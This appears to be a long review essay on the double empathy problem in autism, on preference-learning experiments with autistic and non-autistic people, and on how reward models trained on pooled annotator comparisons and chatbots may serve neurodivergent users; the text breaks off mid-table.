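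In follow-up studies with 96 science and engineering students and 76 adults who weren't students, people who knew about the diagnosis were more willing to work with him. Knowing about it didn't make the students keener to meet him or hear more. All three studies used the same man and the same story, so they can't show whether disclosure would help observers read other autistic people. It could even make observers less accurate if they rely on a stereotype instead of paying attention to the person.

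### Movement and Mind-space

Edey and colleagues think the explanation lies partly in how people move. On their account, people learn which movements go with which mental states partly by moving their own bodies, so they find it easier to read others who move as they do. The films by autistic people had 0.79 standard deviations more jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. The autistic and non-autistic makers' ideas for the films seem to have been equally clear, because other non-autistic people understood both groups' spoken plans equally well.

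Schuster and colleagues tested this account directly by comparing the jerk in each film with the jerk in the viewer's own film of the same word. In the UK, accuracy fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation of mismatch. This gives the account some support, but a difference in average jerk would have to be very large to explain a gap of 7 to 9 points. The mismatch had no effect in Japan, where the researchers had expected movement to matter less, citing research that Japanese people express feelings less through their bodies.

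Autistic viewers didn't find autistic people's films easier to read, although they should have if similar movement were enough. Edey and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Autistic people's movements may vary so much that one autistic person doesn't move much like another. Or autistic people may have learned to read both styles, because they move in one way and have spent their lives around people who move in the other.

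In 2019, Conway, Catmur and Bird proposed the "Mind-space" account, which centres on the idea that reading people depends on whom one has known. *The social self* describes people as representing others by points in a space whose many dimensions are traits. To read someone's mind, an observer must locate the person in this space and then apply what they have learned from experience about people in that part of it. The observer can therefore go wrong by misplacing the person or by knowing too little about similar people.

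Suppose an observer has learned that most people who go quiet after a compliment are annoyed, and only one in six is pleased. The observer has also known a few people for whom going quiet means nothing in particular, so that the odds are even. A new colleague goes quiet after a compliment. If the observer is 95 per cent sure that the colleague is like most people, the chance that they are pleased comes out at

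0.95 × 1/6 + 0.05 × 1/2 ≈ 0.18

If the colleague then explains that they are autistic, and the observer rightly places them among the few, the estimate rises to 0.5. This is one way disclosure could improve accuracy, but it only works for observers who have known such people. Others learn that their usual rule doesn't apply, but not what to use instead.

Mind-space would also explain why non-autistic people might read autistic people less well than autistic people read them. Most autistic people spend their lives among non-autistic people, while many non-autistic people know few autistic people well. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* reports some evidence that observers' impressions depend on their knowledge of autism and the quality of their contact with autistic people. This fits the Mind-space account, although it concerns liking rather than accuracy. In inverse reinforcement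 learning terms, Mind-space amounts to using a different behaviour model for each region of the space, whereas standard methods use one for everybody.

### Is the double empathy problem a theory?

Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that researchers have defined the idea too loosely to test it. They say it has a weak "derivation chain", the series of steps from a concept to a prediction to a measurement. They also accuse researchers of the "jingle-jangle" fallacy, treating different things as the same because they share a name, or the same thing as different because it has several names. They advise against applying the idea in settings such as clinical practice until the theory is stronger. *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, an article in The Conversation, makes the argument in plainer terms and notes that the idea has attracted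 interest as a possible explanation for problems as varied as poor mental health and systemic racism.

Bollen and van Grunsven (*In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis*, 2025) reply that this warning is mistaken on both ethical and scientific grounds. They see the hypothesis as an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research. Their point has some force, because advice to wait isn't neutral. A clinician who sets Milton's account aside will still have to interpret an autistic patient's behaviour, and may fall back on assuming that any misunderstanding is the patient's fault.

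But the complaint about vagueness fits the experiments. Researchers have counted naming a triangle's intention, guessing an event from a face, tracking sadness, liking a stranger, retelling a story and enjoying a task as tests of the same idea. These tests can give different results, and they have. When mixed chains retold stories well, defenders of the idea could reasonably answer that retelling isn't empathy, but the 2020 retelling result had been some of the strongest evidence for it. A more precise version might claim only that non-autistic people who know few autistic people misread their expressions and movements. That claim would be easier to refute, and it is the part of Milton's argument with the most evidence.

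## Whose preferences are harder for other people to learn?

A person's likes can be hard to learn even when there is no face or movement to interpret. Suppose an office manager orders lunches for a new colleague and hears how much they enjoyed each one. The manager starts from what most people like and adjusts after each meal. Children seem to do something similar. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that when children use statistical information to work out what other people like, their inferences match a simple model from economics.

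Gabriela Rosenblau, a cognitive neuroscientist, has studied this kind of guessing in autistic and non-autistic people. Her participants guess how much a stranger likes something and then see the stranger's own rating. They don't have to infer what the stranger wants from a glance or a silence, so the behaviour model matters much less than in inverse reinforcement learning. Most of the difficulty lies in the learner's starting expectation, P(want) in the tea example, and in how the learner revises it.

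### The first study

In *Neurocognitive mechanisms of social inferences in typical and autistic adolescents*, Rosenblau, Korn and colleagues (2019) tested 26 non-autistic and 20 autistic adolescents in a brain scanner. Each participant guessed, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much three other young people liked various foods, activities and fashion items. There were 40 items for each peer and none appeared twice, so feedback on one item helped only if participants applied it to others.

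The researchers wrote down seven rules that a participant might follow and checked which came closest to the guesses people made. The simplest was the "no-learning" rule:

guess = b₀ + b₁ × own rating

Someone who follows this rule starts from how much they like the item themselves, shifts or stretches that number, and ignores all feedback. The most elaborate rule starts from what adolescents in general think of the item, which the researchers measured by surveying 99 others:

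guess = γ × (old estimate + α × error × r) + (1 − γ) × average rating

The error is the gap between the peer's last rating and what the participant expected. The learning rate α sets how strongly the participant reacts to that error, and r is the correlation between the two items among the people surveyed. Here γ is the weight on what the participant has learned about this peer, not a discount rate.

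Suppose a participant expects a peer to rate bananas at 6, and the peer gives them 10. The error is 4. If α is 0.5 and the correlation between bananas and apples is 0.6, the estimate for apples goes up by 1.2, say from 5.5 to 6.7. If adolescents rate apples at 7.5 on average and γ is 0.5, the participant guesses 7.1.

In *Incorporating social knowledge structures into computational models*, Frolichs, Rosenblau and Korn (2022) call the average person a "reference point" and the level of detail "granularity". A fine-grained learner uses a separate correlation for every pair of items, while a coarse-grained one groups all fruit together. They found that people also combine a reference point with granularity when they learn about strangers' personalities. For instance, someone who hears that a stranger is polite will expect them to be friendly too.

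In the scanner study, the elaborate rule fitted the non-autistic group best and the no-learning rule fitted the autistic group best. Activity in one brain region also tracked people's own preferences more closely in the autistic group. When a journal published the study under the same title, Rosenblau, Korn and colleagues (2021) kept the conclusion that autistic adolescents rely only on their own preferences when they make social inferences. An article in George Washington University's magazine *Inside Autism* illustrates the idea with an autistic person who likes peaches and keeps recommending them to someone who dislikes similar fruit. As late as 2025, the review *Using the cognitive rigidity-flexibility dimension to deepen our understanding* suggested interpreting the finding as a sign of rigidity.

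The evidence did not fully support that conclusion. Both groups had a median error of 2.49 points, and their errors shrank at about the same rate during the task. People who ignored all feedback shouldn't improve, unless the later items were easier. A formal comparison also did not establish that the groups followed different rules. Rosenblau and colleagues attribute this to how much the autistic participants varied.

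The autistic adolescents did mention item categories less often when they described the peers afterwards. Rosenblau and colleagues report that the adolescents also mentioned personality traits less often, but their test statistic for this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.004 they print, so either the statistic or the printed p-value must be wrong.

Rosenblau and colleagues had no survey of autistic adolescents, so they couldn't test whether autistic participants were starting from what autistic people tend to like. If a participant's own tastes resembled those of other autistic people, starting from either would produce similar guesses. The researchers acknowledged this but doubted that autistic adolescents get much chance to learn about autistic peers.

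*Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* cites research showing that people in general project their own preferences onto others, and argues that this is reasonable when they have no evidence that the others' preferences differ.

### A larger study with autistic preferences included

Shannon Cahalan, Rosenblau and four colleagues ran three online experiments to fill the gap and published them in *Nature Mental Health* in June 2026. *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments and includes an interview with Cahalan about them.

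In the first experiment, 228 non-autistic adults, 125 non-autistic adolescents and 255 autistic adolescents rated 120 foods and activities by choosing one of six emoji faces. The autistic adolescents' preferences varied more from person to person than either other group's. On average, they gave higher ratings to candy, art supplies and writing supplies, and lower ratings to salads, vegetables and fitness equipment. Their ratings also followed categories more strictly, so someone who loved one kind of fast food tended to love the rest.

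Some of the extra variety could come from how people used the scale. If more of the autistic adolescents tended to choose the happiest and saddest faces, their ratings would spread out even if their preferences were no more varied than anyone else's.

In the second experiment, 191 non-autistic adults did the guessing task. Of these, 98 learned about non-autistic teenagers and 93 about autistic teenagers, without knowing which. The adults who learned about autistic teenagers were less accurate. They made more errors at first and then steadily improved.

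In the third experiment, 83 autistic adolescents learned about non-autistic teenagers and 119 learned about autistic ones. Like the adults, the autistic adolescents were more accurate about the non-autistic teenagers, although Cahalan and colleagues had expected them to predict autistic peers better.

They also used the feedback, and the fine-grained rule described their guesses as well as it did the adults'. This contradicts the earlier claim that autistic adolescents rely only on their own tastes. The new result is more credible because the study used larger samples and surveyed autistic people's preferences. The preprint *Rethinking the double empathy problem* reports that learners in both groups started with detailed knowledge of what people of their own neurotype tend to like.

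The finding that everyone learns in much the same way has limits. A few autistic participants couldn't finish because the rules of the task were too demanding, and their learning may well have differed most. Among those who finished, people with more autistic traits took in feedback more slowly, and people with more rigid behaviour made larger errors. The six-point scale also limits the size of errors, since someone who always guesses 3 or 4 can never be off by more than three points. Only 55 girls took part in the main tasks, too few to detect reliable differences between girls and boys.

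The fine-grained rule may not have been the best choice for learning about the autistic teenagers. If a teenager's ratings strictly follow categories, their rating of a burger is strong evidence of how they would rate chips and pizza, and a coarse-grained learner would use that. This is speculation, but it would be another way that a method suited to most people can do worse on a minority.

### How variety produces error

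Cahalan and colleagues suspect that autistic teenagers were harder to predict because their preferences are so varied. A small calculation shows how this could work. Let 0 be the average liking for some food, with positive numbers for above-average liking and negative numbers for below-average liking. The variance is the average squared distance from 0. A learner expects people's liking to have a variance of 1 and then gets one observation of a particular person. That observation is the person's true liking plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1.

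The learner has equal reason to trust the observation and the starting expectation, so the best estimate is halfway between them. Half of the person's distance from the average remains as error, along with half of the noise, and squaring turns each half into a quarter:

expected squared error = ¼ × variance of the group + ¼ × variance of the noise

For a group whose variance really is 1, that comes to 0.5. For a group whose variance is 4, it comes to 1.25. (The 4 makes the arithmetic easy and isn't an estimate of how much more autistic preferences vary.)

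In the second group, a true liking of 2 is not unusual, but after one observation the learner will estimate it at 1 on average, half its true value.

A learner who knew that the second group had a variance of 4 would give the observation a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, which would make the expected error 0.8. With the weight of 0.5, the expected error is 0.75 higher for the second group than for the first. Of that difference, 0.45 comes from the wrong starting expectation. The other 0.30 comes from the greater variety within the second group, and no starting expectation could remove it.

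More evidence shrinks both parts. With n observations, the learner's expected error is (variance + n) / (n + 1)²:

| Observations of the person | Error, group with variance 1 | Error, group with variance 4 | Error, variance 4, if the learner knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

After nine observations, the learner is almost as accurate about the varied group as about the other group. Similarly, the adults in the second experiment did worse with the autistic teenagers at first but then improved.

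The calculation can also account for the autistic adolescents' results. Suppose a learner expects a variance of 4 because people of their own neurotype vary that much. After one observation, the expected error is 0.80 for someone from their own group and 0.68 for someone from the less varied group. The learner predicts members of the second group better, despite expecting the wrong variance, because those members are more alike.

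The real groups differed in their averages as well as in their variety. An expected average that is wrong by 1 adds 0.25 to the learner's error after one observation and 0.01 after nine. An adult would have made this mistake by expecting an autistic teenager to like salad as much as other teenagers do.

### Two readings of the same result

The preprint says that the findings contradict the double empathy problem, while the press release, George Washington University's *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), calls them new evidence for it. Both describe the same data, but they use "double empathy problem" to refer to different claims.

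The preprint tests the prediction that each group is less accurate about the other group than about its own. The non-autistic adults fitted this prediction, but the autistic adolescents were more accurate about the other group than about their own, so on this reading the theory failed.

According to the release, the theory holds that communication barriers come from differences in how each group interprets the social world, not from a lack of empathy in autistic people. The results support the claim about empathy, since autistic adolescents learned about others much as non-autistic adults did. But they fit poorly with the claim that the groups interpret the social world differently, because the groups used similar learning strategies. Rosenblau's explanation in the release is that autistic people's preferences are more varied and so harder to predict from typical social assumptions. That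 explanation doesn't attribute the difficulty to autistic people's abilities, but it doesn't make the difficulty mutual either.

The preprint's reading is more accurate for the prediction it tests, but Milton may not be committed to that prediction. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson had already doubted that he was.

The difference in variety could also be hiding an advantage in reading one's own neurotype. In the calculation, both learners make larger errors about the more varied group, but the learner who expects a variance of 4 has an error of 0.80 about that group, compared with 1.25 for the learner who expects a variance of 1. To detect such an advantage, researchers would have to compare autistic and non-autistic learners on the same autistic teenagers. In this study the non-autistic learners were young adults and the autistic learners were adolescents, so age could explain any difference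 between them. Also giving the task to autistic adults and non-autistic adolescents would help separate the effects of age and neurotype.

### Misreading without a false stereotype

The learner in the calculation correctly expects an average of 0 for both groups. The learner's only mistake is to think that people in the varied group are more alike than they are, and even without that mistake, the errors about them would be larger than those about the other group. People can therefore misread a group systematically without holding any false stereotype about it, and so can an algorithm that starts from an average, including one pooled from many raters. Cahalan makes the related point in the interview with Dolan that average autistic preferences are less likely to match what a particular autistic person likes.

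The effect is greatest when evidence about the individual is scarce, as with a new user or someone who rarely says what they think. Knowing which group the person belongs to would help somewhat. In the calculation, it reduces the error after one observation from 1.25 to 0.80, which is still well above 0.50. Cahalan and colleagues didn't tell participants whether a teenager was autistic, so the participants had no cue to rely less on their usual expectations.

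Asking everyone the same number of questions will therefore produce less accurate estimates of the varied group's preferences. One observation reduces the error to 0.50 for the group with a variance of 1. The group with a variance of 4 needs two observations to reach that level if the learner is given the variance, and three if it isn't.

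## Whose judgements does a reward model trained on comparisons reproduce?

The office manager who orders lunches starts from what most people like and then adjusts to the new colleague. A reward model for a chatbot usually learns only what most people like. It learns from many annotators at once, and developers usually give it no information about who made each choice, so it can't adjust to anyone in particular.

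### From a click to a score

An annotator reads a question and two answers, then clicks on the better answer. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The reward model is a neural network that reads a question with one answer and outputs a single number, the score s. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the chance of a click:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

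This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β fixed at 1, so only the difference between the scores matters.

Suppose the network gives a hedged answer a score of 1.2 and a direct answer 0.9. It predicts that the annotator will choose the hedged answer 57 per cent of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual choice, which is 0.55 if the annotator chooses the hedged answer and 0.85 if they choose the direct one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the stored comparisons, and an unexpected choice moves the scores further than an expected one. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

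Using one set of scores for many people assumes that an answer is worth the same to all of them. It also assumes that they are equally consistent, so that when two answers' scores differ by 0.3, each person chooses the higher-scoring one 57 per cent of the time. Finally, it assumes that each choice reflects what the annotator values. An annotator may instead pick the shorter answer because they are tired, or the answer they think their employer would like, and the network is trained on these choices in the same way as on any others.

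### Ninety who mildly agree and ten who don't

Suppose 90 per cent of annotators slightly prefer the hedged answer, with a score difference of 0.3, and 10 per cent strongly prefer the direct one, with a difference of −4. The first group chooses the hedged answer 57.4 per cent of the time and the second group 1.8 per cent. Pooled together, the annotators choose it at a rate of

0.9 × 0.574 + 0.1 × 0.018 ≈ 0.519

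The reward model therefore scores the hedged answer higher, by about 0.08. But the average of the annotators' score differences is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.13, which favours the direct answer. A chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would hedge every time, although the hedged answer is preferred in only 51.9 per cent of comparisons.

| Share who strongly prefer the direct answer | Hedged answer chosen | Difference the model learns | Average difference |
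|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54.7% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 51.9% | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 15% | 49.1% | −0.04 | −0.35 |

The average favours the direct answer once the minority exceeds 7 per cent, but the model favours it only once the minority exceeds 13 per cent. Stronger feelings among the minority would hardly change the result, because the rate at which they choose an answer can't fall below 0 per cent. If their difference were −40 instead of −4, the pooled rate would fall only from 51.9 to 51.7 per cent.

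It would be too quick to conclude that the model has wronged the minority. The −4 records only that these people choose the direct answer 98 times in 100. They might feel strongly, or they might have a mild preference and choose very steadily. If they feel no more strongly than the majority, the average feeling is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.24 in favour of the hedged answer, and the model has ranked the two correctly. By fixing β at 1 for everyone, the formula counts steadiness as strength of preference. This could matter for autistic annotators if they are as consistent about chatbot answers as Farmer and colleagues found autistic adults to be about consumer products. (The 10 per cent in the example could be anyone. Nothing in it depends on autistic people preferring direct answers.)

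### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the annotator had in mind. They imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on their feedback makes it mention the grant less. This saves most students a small annoyance but leaves poorer students without information they need.

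Their main theorem describes what a reward model does with such data in general. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and the network is flexible enough to give each answer any score, then with unlimited data it ranks answers by their Borda count:

Borda count of A = average, over the available answers B, of P(A chosen over B)

The name comes from a voting rule, which was the same as ranking by total wins in the earlier example where Bradley-Terry scores put the wrong answer first.

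Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank a hedged answer first, a direct answer second and a curt one last. The other 40 rank the direct answer first, the curt one second and the hedged one last. If annotators compare only the hedged and direct answers, the hedged answer wins by 60 to 40. With the curt answer included, the direct answer gets 140 wins (40 against the hedged answer and 100 against the curt one), while the hedged answer gets 120. Adding an answer that nobody ranks first changes whose favourite wins, so a minority's influence depends partly on which answers the developer generates for comparison.

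Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 pretended to like the direct answer least, its total would drop to 80 and their own favourite would win.

If the variation that hidden context causes is random and follows the same pattern for every answer, the reward model generally ranks answers by their average value. Passing moods might meet that condition, but a group's consistent dislike of one kind of answer doesn't, and collecting more data of the same kind may not help then. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. They don't assume that this ranking is always the right goal, however, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

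Their proposed remedy is for the reward model to learn a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was more harmless. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves accounted for. In one version of the method, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the annotators were applying different standards, even though the data had no labels for which standard each had used.

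They then scored each answer near the bottom of its range. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The most cautious version did so for 13 per cent, while its accuracy about helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 for the ordinary model. In the hedging example, similar caution might protect the 10 per cent if the model learned how low they rate the hedged answer. But a wide range shows only that people disagree, not whether they differ in neurotype, in income or in how they read the instructions.

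Later researchers have tried to protect particular groups directly. In 2024 Ramesh and colleagues proposed a training method that prioritises the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. The method requires a group label for each comparison, so it could protect neurodivergent annotators only if the developer had recorded who they were.

### Judging the result or the decision

Two people can want the same thing and still compare behaviour differently. Reward learning researchers often ask people to choose between two short clips of a robot or a simulated character, and the usual model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to pick the larger total. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond instead to regret, or how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

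Suppose a robot could earn a total of 8 from the start of either clip. In the first clip it earns 5 by a clumsy route that leaves nothing more to earn, so its regret is 3. In the second it earns only 1 before the clip ends, but it has made no mistakes and can still earn the remaining 7, so its regret is 0. Someone who judges by the total reward in each clip prefers the first with a probability of 98 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for someone who judges by regret. An algorithm that assumes people judge by total reward will infer goals quite different from those of the person who judges by regret.

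Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than total reward did, and that reward functions learned with the regret model produced behaviour that matched people's preferences better. They also proved that, given unlimited choices made according to regret, an algorithm can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas the total-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings. These results are a good reason to prefer regret as a default, but the regret model still applies one rule to everyone. If some people in a pool judge by regret and others by total reward, the rule each person used is hidden context.

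In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the mismatch by making people fit the model. They showed participants the quantities that the model assumes people use, trained them to follow a particular model, or reworded the question. All three interventions shifted people's choices towards the intended model. They aimed to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

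Explicit instructions could help someone whose usual way of comparing things is uncommon, because they no longer have to guess which comparison the researchers had in mind. But the annotator still has to do the adapting. Someone who finds the required method unnatural might follow it badly or drop out, and the remaining data would look as if the model suited everyone. Showing people the underlying quantities has a more basic limit, because calculating them requires a known reward function. An experimenter can assign one in a game, but a chatbot developer collects comparisons because nobody has written one down.

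### Who gets to be an annotator

Developers also influence judgements by choosing who makes them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares how laboratories have done this. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the process as aligning the model "to our preferences", meaning the researchers' own. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

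That threshold could exclude people who differ from the researchers in only one respect. An applicant might agree with them on 90 per cent of questions about accuracy but only 30 per cent of questions about tone. If three questions in ten are about tone and the rest are about accuracy, the applicant's overall agreement is 72 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the researchers would reject a reliable judge of accuracy for having an unusual sense of what sounds polite.

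Anthropic's researchers took a looser approach in a paper from the same year, letting annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. They selected annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They didn't filter annotators by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. This leaves more room for unusual judgements about content, but choosing people for the way they converse could favour some neurotypes if the assessor has a conventional idea of a good conversation.

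Neither approach defines a good answer in much detail. OpenAI asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that an annotator given this instruction wouldn't know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. An annotator who finds small talk helpful and one who finds it distracting could both follow the instruction faithfully and choose different answers.

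Neurotype doesn't come up in Coyne's comparison. OpenAI's paper reports a voluntary survey of its annotators that covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability. Without records of neurotype, nobody can check whether neurodivergent annotators chose differently, or whether there were any. Arzberger (2026) argues more broadly that developers routinely treat annotators as interchangeable, even though their experience and culture affect what they consider fair.

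### Outvoted on ableism

*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) offers a rare view of what happens when annotators disagree about language concerning autism. It contains 2,400 sentences from Reddit that mention autism or related terms. Nine student volunteers, at least three of whom were neurodivergent, judged whether the sentences were ableist, or devalued disabled people. Three volunteers judged each sentence, and the majority decided its label. They gave yes-or-no judgements rather than comparing chatbot answers, but developers who collect several opinions on the same pair of answers may also combine them by majority vote.

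The annotators cast 7,200 votes, of which 1,023 were for "ableist". Only 242 sentences received that label, each with two or three such votes, so they account for between 484 and 726 of the 1,023. Each remaining vote must have come from an annotator whom the other two overruled, which means that between about 300 and 540 sentences had a single vote for "ableist", more than the number a majority labelled ableist.

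Some of those lone votes were probably mistakes. Agreement between annotators was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In many hard cases the right label depends on who is speaking. Rizvi and colleagues regard labels such as "high-functioning" as ableist, but didn't want to censor an autistic person who uses one while asking for advice. When annotators couldn't tell who had written such a sentence, it ended up as "not ableist". Of 100 sentences with the most disagreement, 48 used medical terminology or stereotypes.

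Rizvi and colleagues released the individual votes without the annotators' identities, so no one can tell from the released data alone whether neurodivergent annotators were outvoted more often. Researchers have since tried giving more weight to annotators of AUTALIC sentences who had more autistic traits and showed less bias against autistic people. The resulting labels agreed with language models slightly less than the majority's labels did, by an average of 0.012 on a similar scale. Weighting by autistic traits alone made no reliable difference. Just three annotators had many autistic traits, and they agreed with one another only modestly, at 0.21. Adding a few autistic annotators to a pool would therefore not show how autistic people in general judge a sentence.

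The way researchers organise the task can also create agreement. When Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues changed the labelling scheme for anti-autistic language in *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (2025), agreement among six annotators rose from worse than chance to moderate. In AUTALIC, annotators who finished sooner after a shared orientation session agreed more with the others. Rizvi and colleagues credit the session, but people who work quickly might simply rely on the most obvious cues.

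Another approach is to keep only the sentences whose labels people agree on. For *Beyond Keywords* (2025), two autistic graduate students checked the labels, and the researchers kept the 283 sentences with full agreement. This gives autistic people the final say and produces a clean test, but it removes the disputed sentences, where a difference between neurotypes would show up.

### What annotators are for

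Whether a lone vote deserves more weight depends on why the developer is asking annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions count because its members represent the public.

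If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, then it is reasonable to overrule an unusual annotator, and Coyne accepts that the pool will tend to resemble the designers. Since such a pool is meant to extend the designers' judgement, it would make more sense to object to using it at all for a product that a much wider public relies on than to object that it contains too few autistic people.

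The case for including neurodivergent annotators is stronger when their judgements serve as evidence. If the question is whether an answer would hurt or mislead someone, the people it might hurt are often best placed to notice. Coyne argues that a pool then needs variety more than proportional representation. At the autism rate WHO reports, a proportional pool of 100 annotators would include about one autistic person, too few to add much variety. If the question is what the community thinks, a proportional sample is appropriate, but the developer should record how opinion is split rather than reduce it to a yes or no.

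Annotators have the authority to decide for the public only if they are a random or representative sample and are independent of the designers. A developer who rejects annotators for disagreeing can't claim that the public has decided. Coyne compares this to laundering, because responsibility for the result seems to pass to the annotators while the designers keep control. Representatives of a divided public ought to disagree, so high agreement isn't a sensible target, and AUTALIC's agreement score of 0.25 might accurately reflect a real division. But if the votes are instead treated as evidence about whether a sentence is harmful, the same score is a reason to be cautious about the label.

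Newer methods still require a choice of role. Some developers have a language model compare the answers using written principles, so no annotators vote and an unusual annotator can't be outvoted. Coyne points out that the designers' preferences then enter through the principles, while the model's reading of words like "harmful" comes from the text it was trained on.

Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities and choosing the role to suit each one. Accuracy calls for evidence from people who know the facts, and offensiveness for evidence about community standards. Coyne leaves tone mostly to the designers, arguing that there is no correct answer and the product belongs to them. That seems right for a choice between cheerful and neutral, but less convincing when tone affects whether someone can use the answer at all. If the 10 per cent in the earlier example choose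 the direct answer because they can't tell what the hedged one advises, their clicks are evidence about whether the answer helps. A developer who treats those clicks as a style preference will miss that evidence.

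## Do language models in use respond to people by neurotypical norms?

A chatbot trained on pooled clicks might learn to write for the majority. Evidence on whether chatbots do this comes from neurodivergent users and from experiments that measure what models write when a prompt mentions autism or ADHD.

### What users report

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, collected Reddit discussions about chatbots from late 2022 to early 2024. They closely read 1,653 posts, comments and replies from communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety (which they count as a form of neurodivergence). One user with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers very neurotypical and needed many rounds of prompting before they matched how the user thinks. An autistic user tried a popular prompt that makes ChatGPT act as a life coach and ask detailed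 questions. Such questions are an obvious way to find out what someone wants, but they made this user's mind go blank, so the user rewrote the prompt and shared the new version.

Other users valued ChatGPT because it can follow and explain neurotypical norms. One autistic user relied on it to make emails follow the unspoken rules that neurotypical people seem to just know. Another asked it to explain why people did things that the user would never do. People with ADHD used it to break daunting tasks into small steps, which might help with the trouble getting started that others call inertia.

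Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, found a similar mix of benefits and risks in 3,984 social media posts by self-identified autistic people, who used ChatGPT to help with planning and to manage their emotions. One risk the paper lists is "automated masking", in which the chatbot's wording displaces the user's own identity. One person might be relieved to have an email rewritten, while another might feel that the same rewrite hides who they are. Posts like these can't show how common either experience is, since most users never write about it.

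In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), eleven autistic workers asked two apparent chatbots about their own communication problems at work. One was GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student posing as a chatbot. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its helpfulness at 5.75 on average and the student's at 4.2. They also felt better understood by GPT-4 (6.05 to 4.75). GPT-4 had been giving longer answers slightly faster, so the researchers matched its length and delay to the student's for the last five participants, who still rated it higher. Participants liked its step-by-step structure and being able to ask questions without fear of reprisal.

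A job coach who works with neurodivergent people then read the conversations. She valued having advice available at any hour, but thought GPT-4 made unfounded assumptions, including that the user was neurotypical, and that some of its advice could do harm. Nobody tried the advice at work during the 90-minute sessions, so the study can't show whether the coach's or the participants' judgment of it was more accurate. The study also doesn't show that GPT-4 gives better advice than people in general, because the student had three years of work experience and someone who knew the participants' workplaces might have done better.

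Job applications show more clearly how conventional language can misrepresent someone. Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users*, analysed 348 conversations between 271 users and a GPT-4 career chatbot on an employment platform for neurodivergent people, and interviewed 15 neurodivergent people. The chatbot could read users' profiles, including their diagnoses, yet it described applicants in stock phrases such as "thrives in fast-paced environments". Participants found these phrases inauthentic. The phrases also describe the kind of workplace that neurodivergent users often avoid, so an application that uses them could help someone get an interview for a job that would make them unhappy.

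Some faults in these letters are unrelated to neurotype. One included a made-up degree in graphic design, an error that could happen to any applicant. The study also had no neurotypical users for comparison. But the harm may be uneven, because people who knew more about AI could steer the chatbot towards better answers, while others sometimes took its mistakes as a sign of their own shortcomings.

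### What changes when the prompt mentions a neurotype

If a chatbot assumes that its users are neurotypical, telling it that a user is neurodivergent should help. Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested this in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, using a benchmark called NDBench. They asked one Claude model and one GPT model 24 questions under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The first condition had no system prompt. The second used an invented profile of a user who was autistic, ADHD, dyslexic, or both autistic and ADHD, with their traits and preferred style of answer. The third added instructions to the profile, including one not to advise the user to "seem normal", "act neurotypical" or "mask".

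Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it encouraged masking. The averages were:

| Model | No system prompt | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
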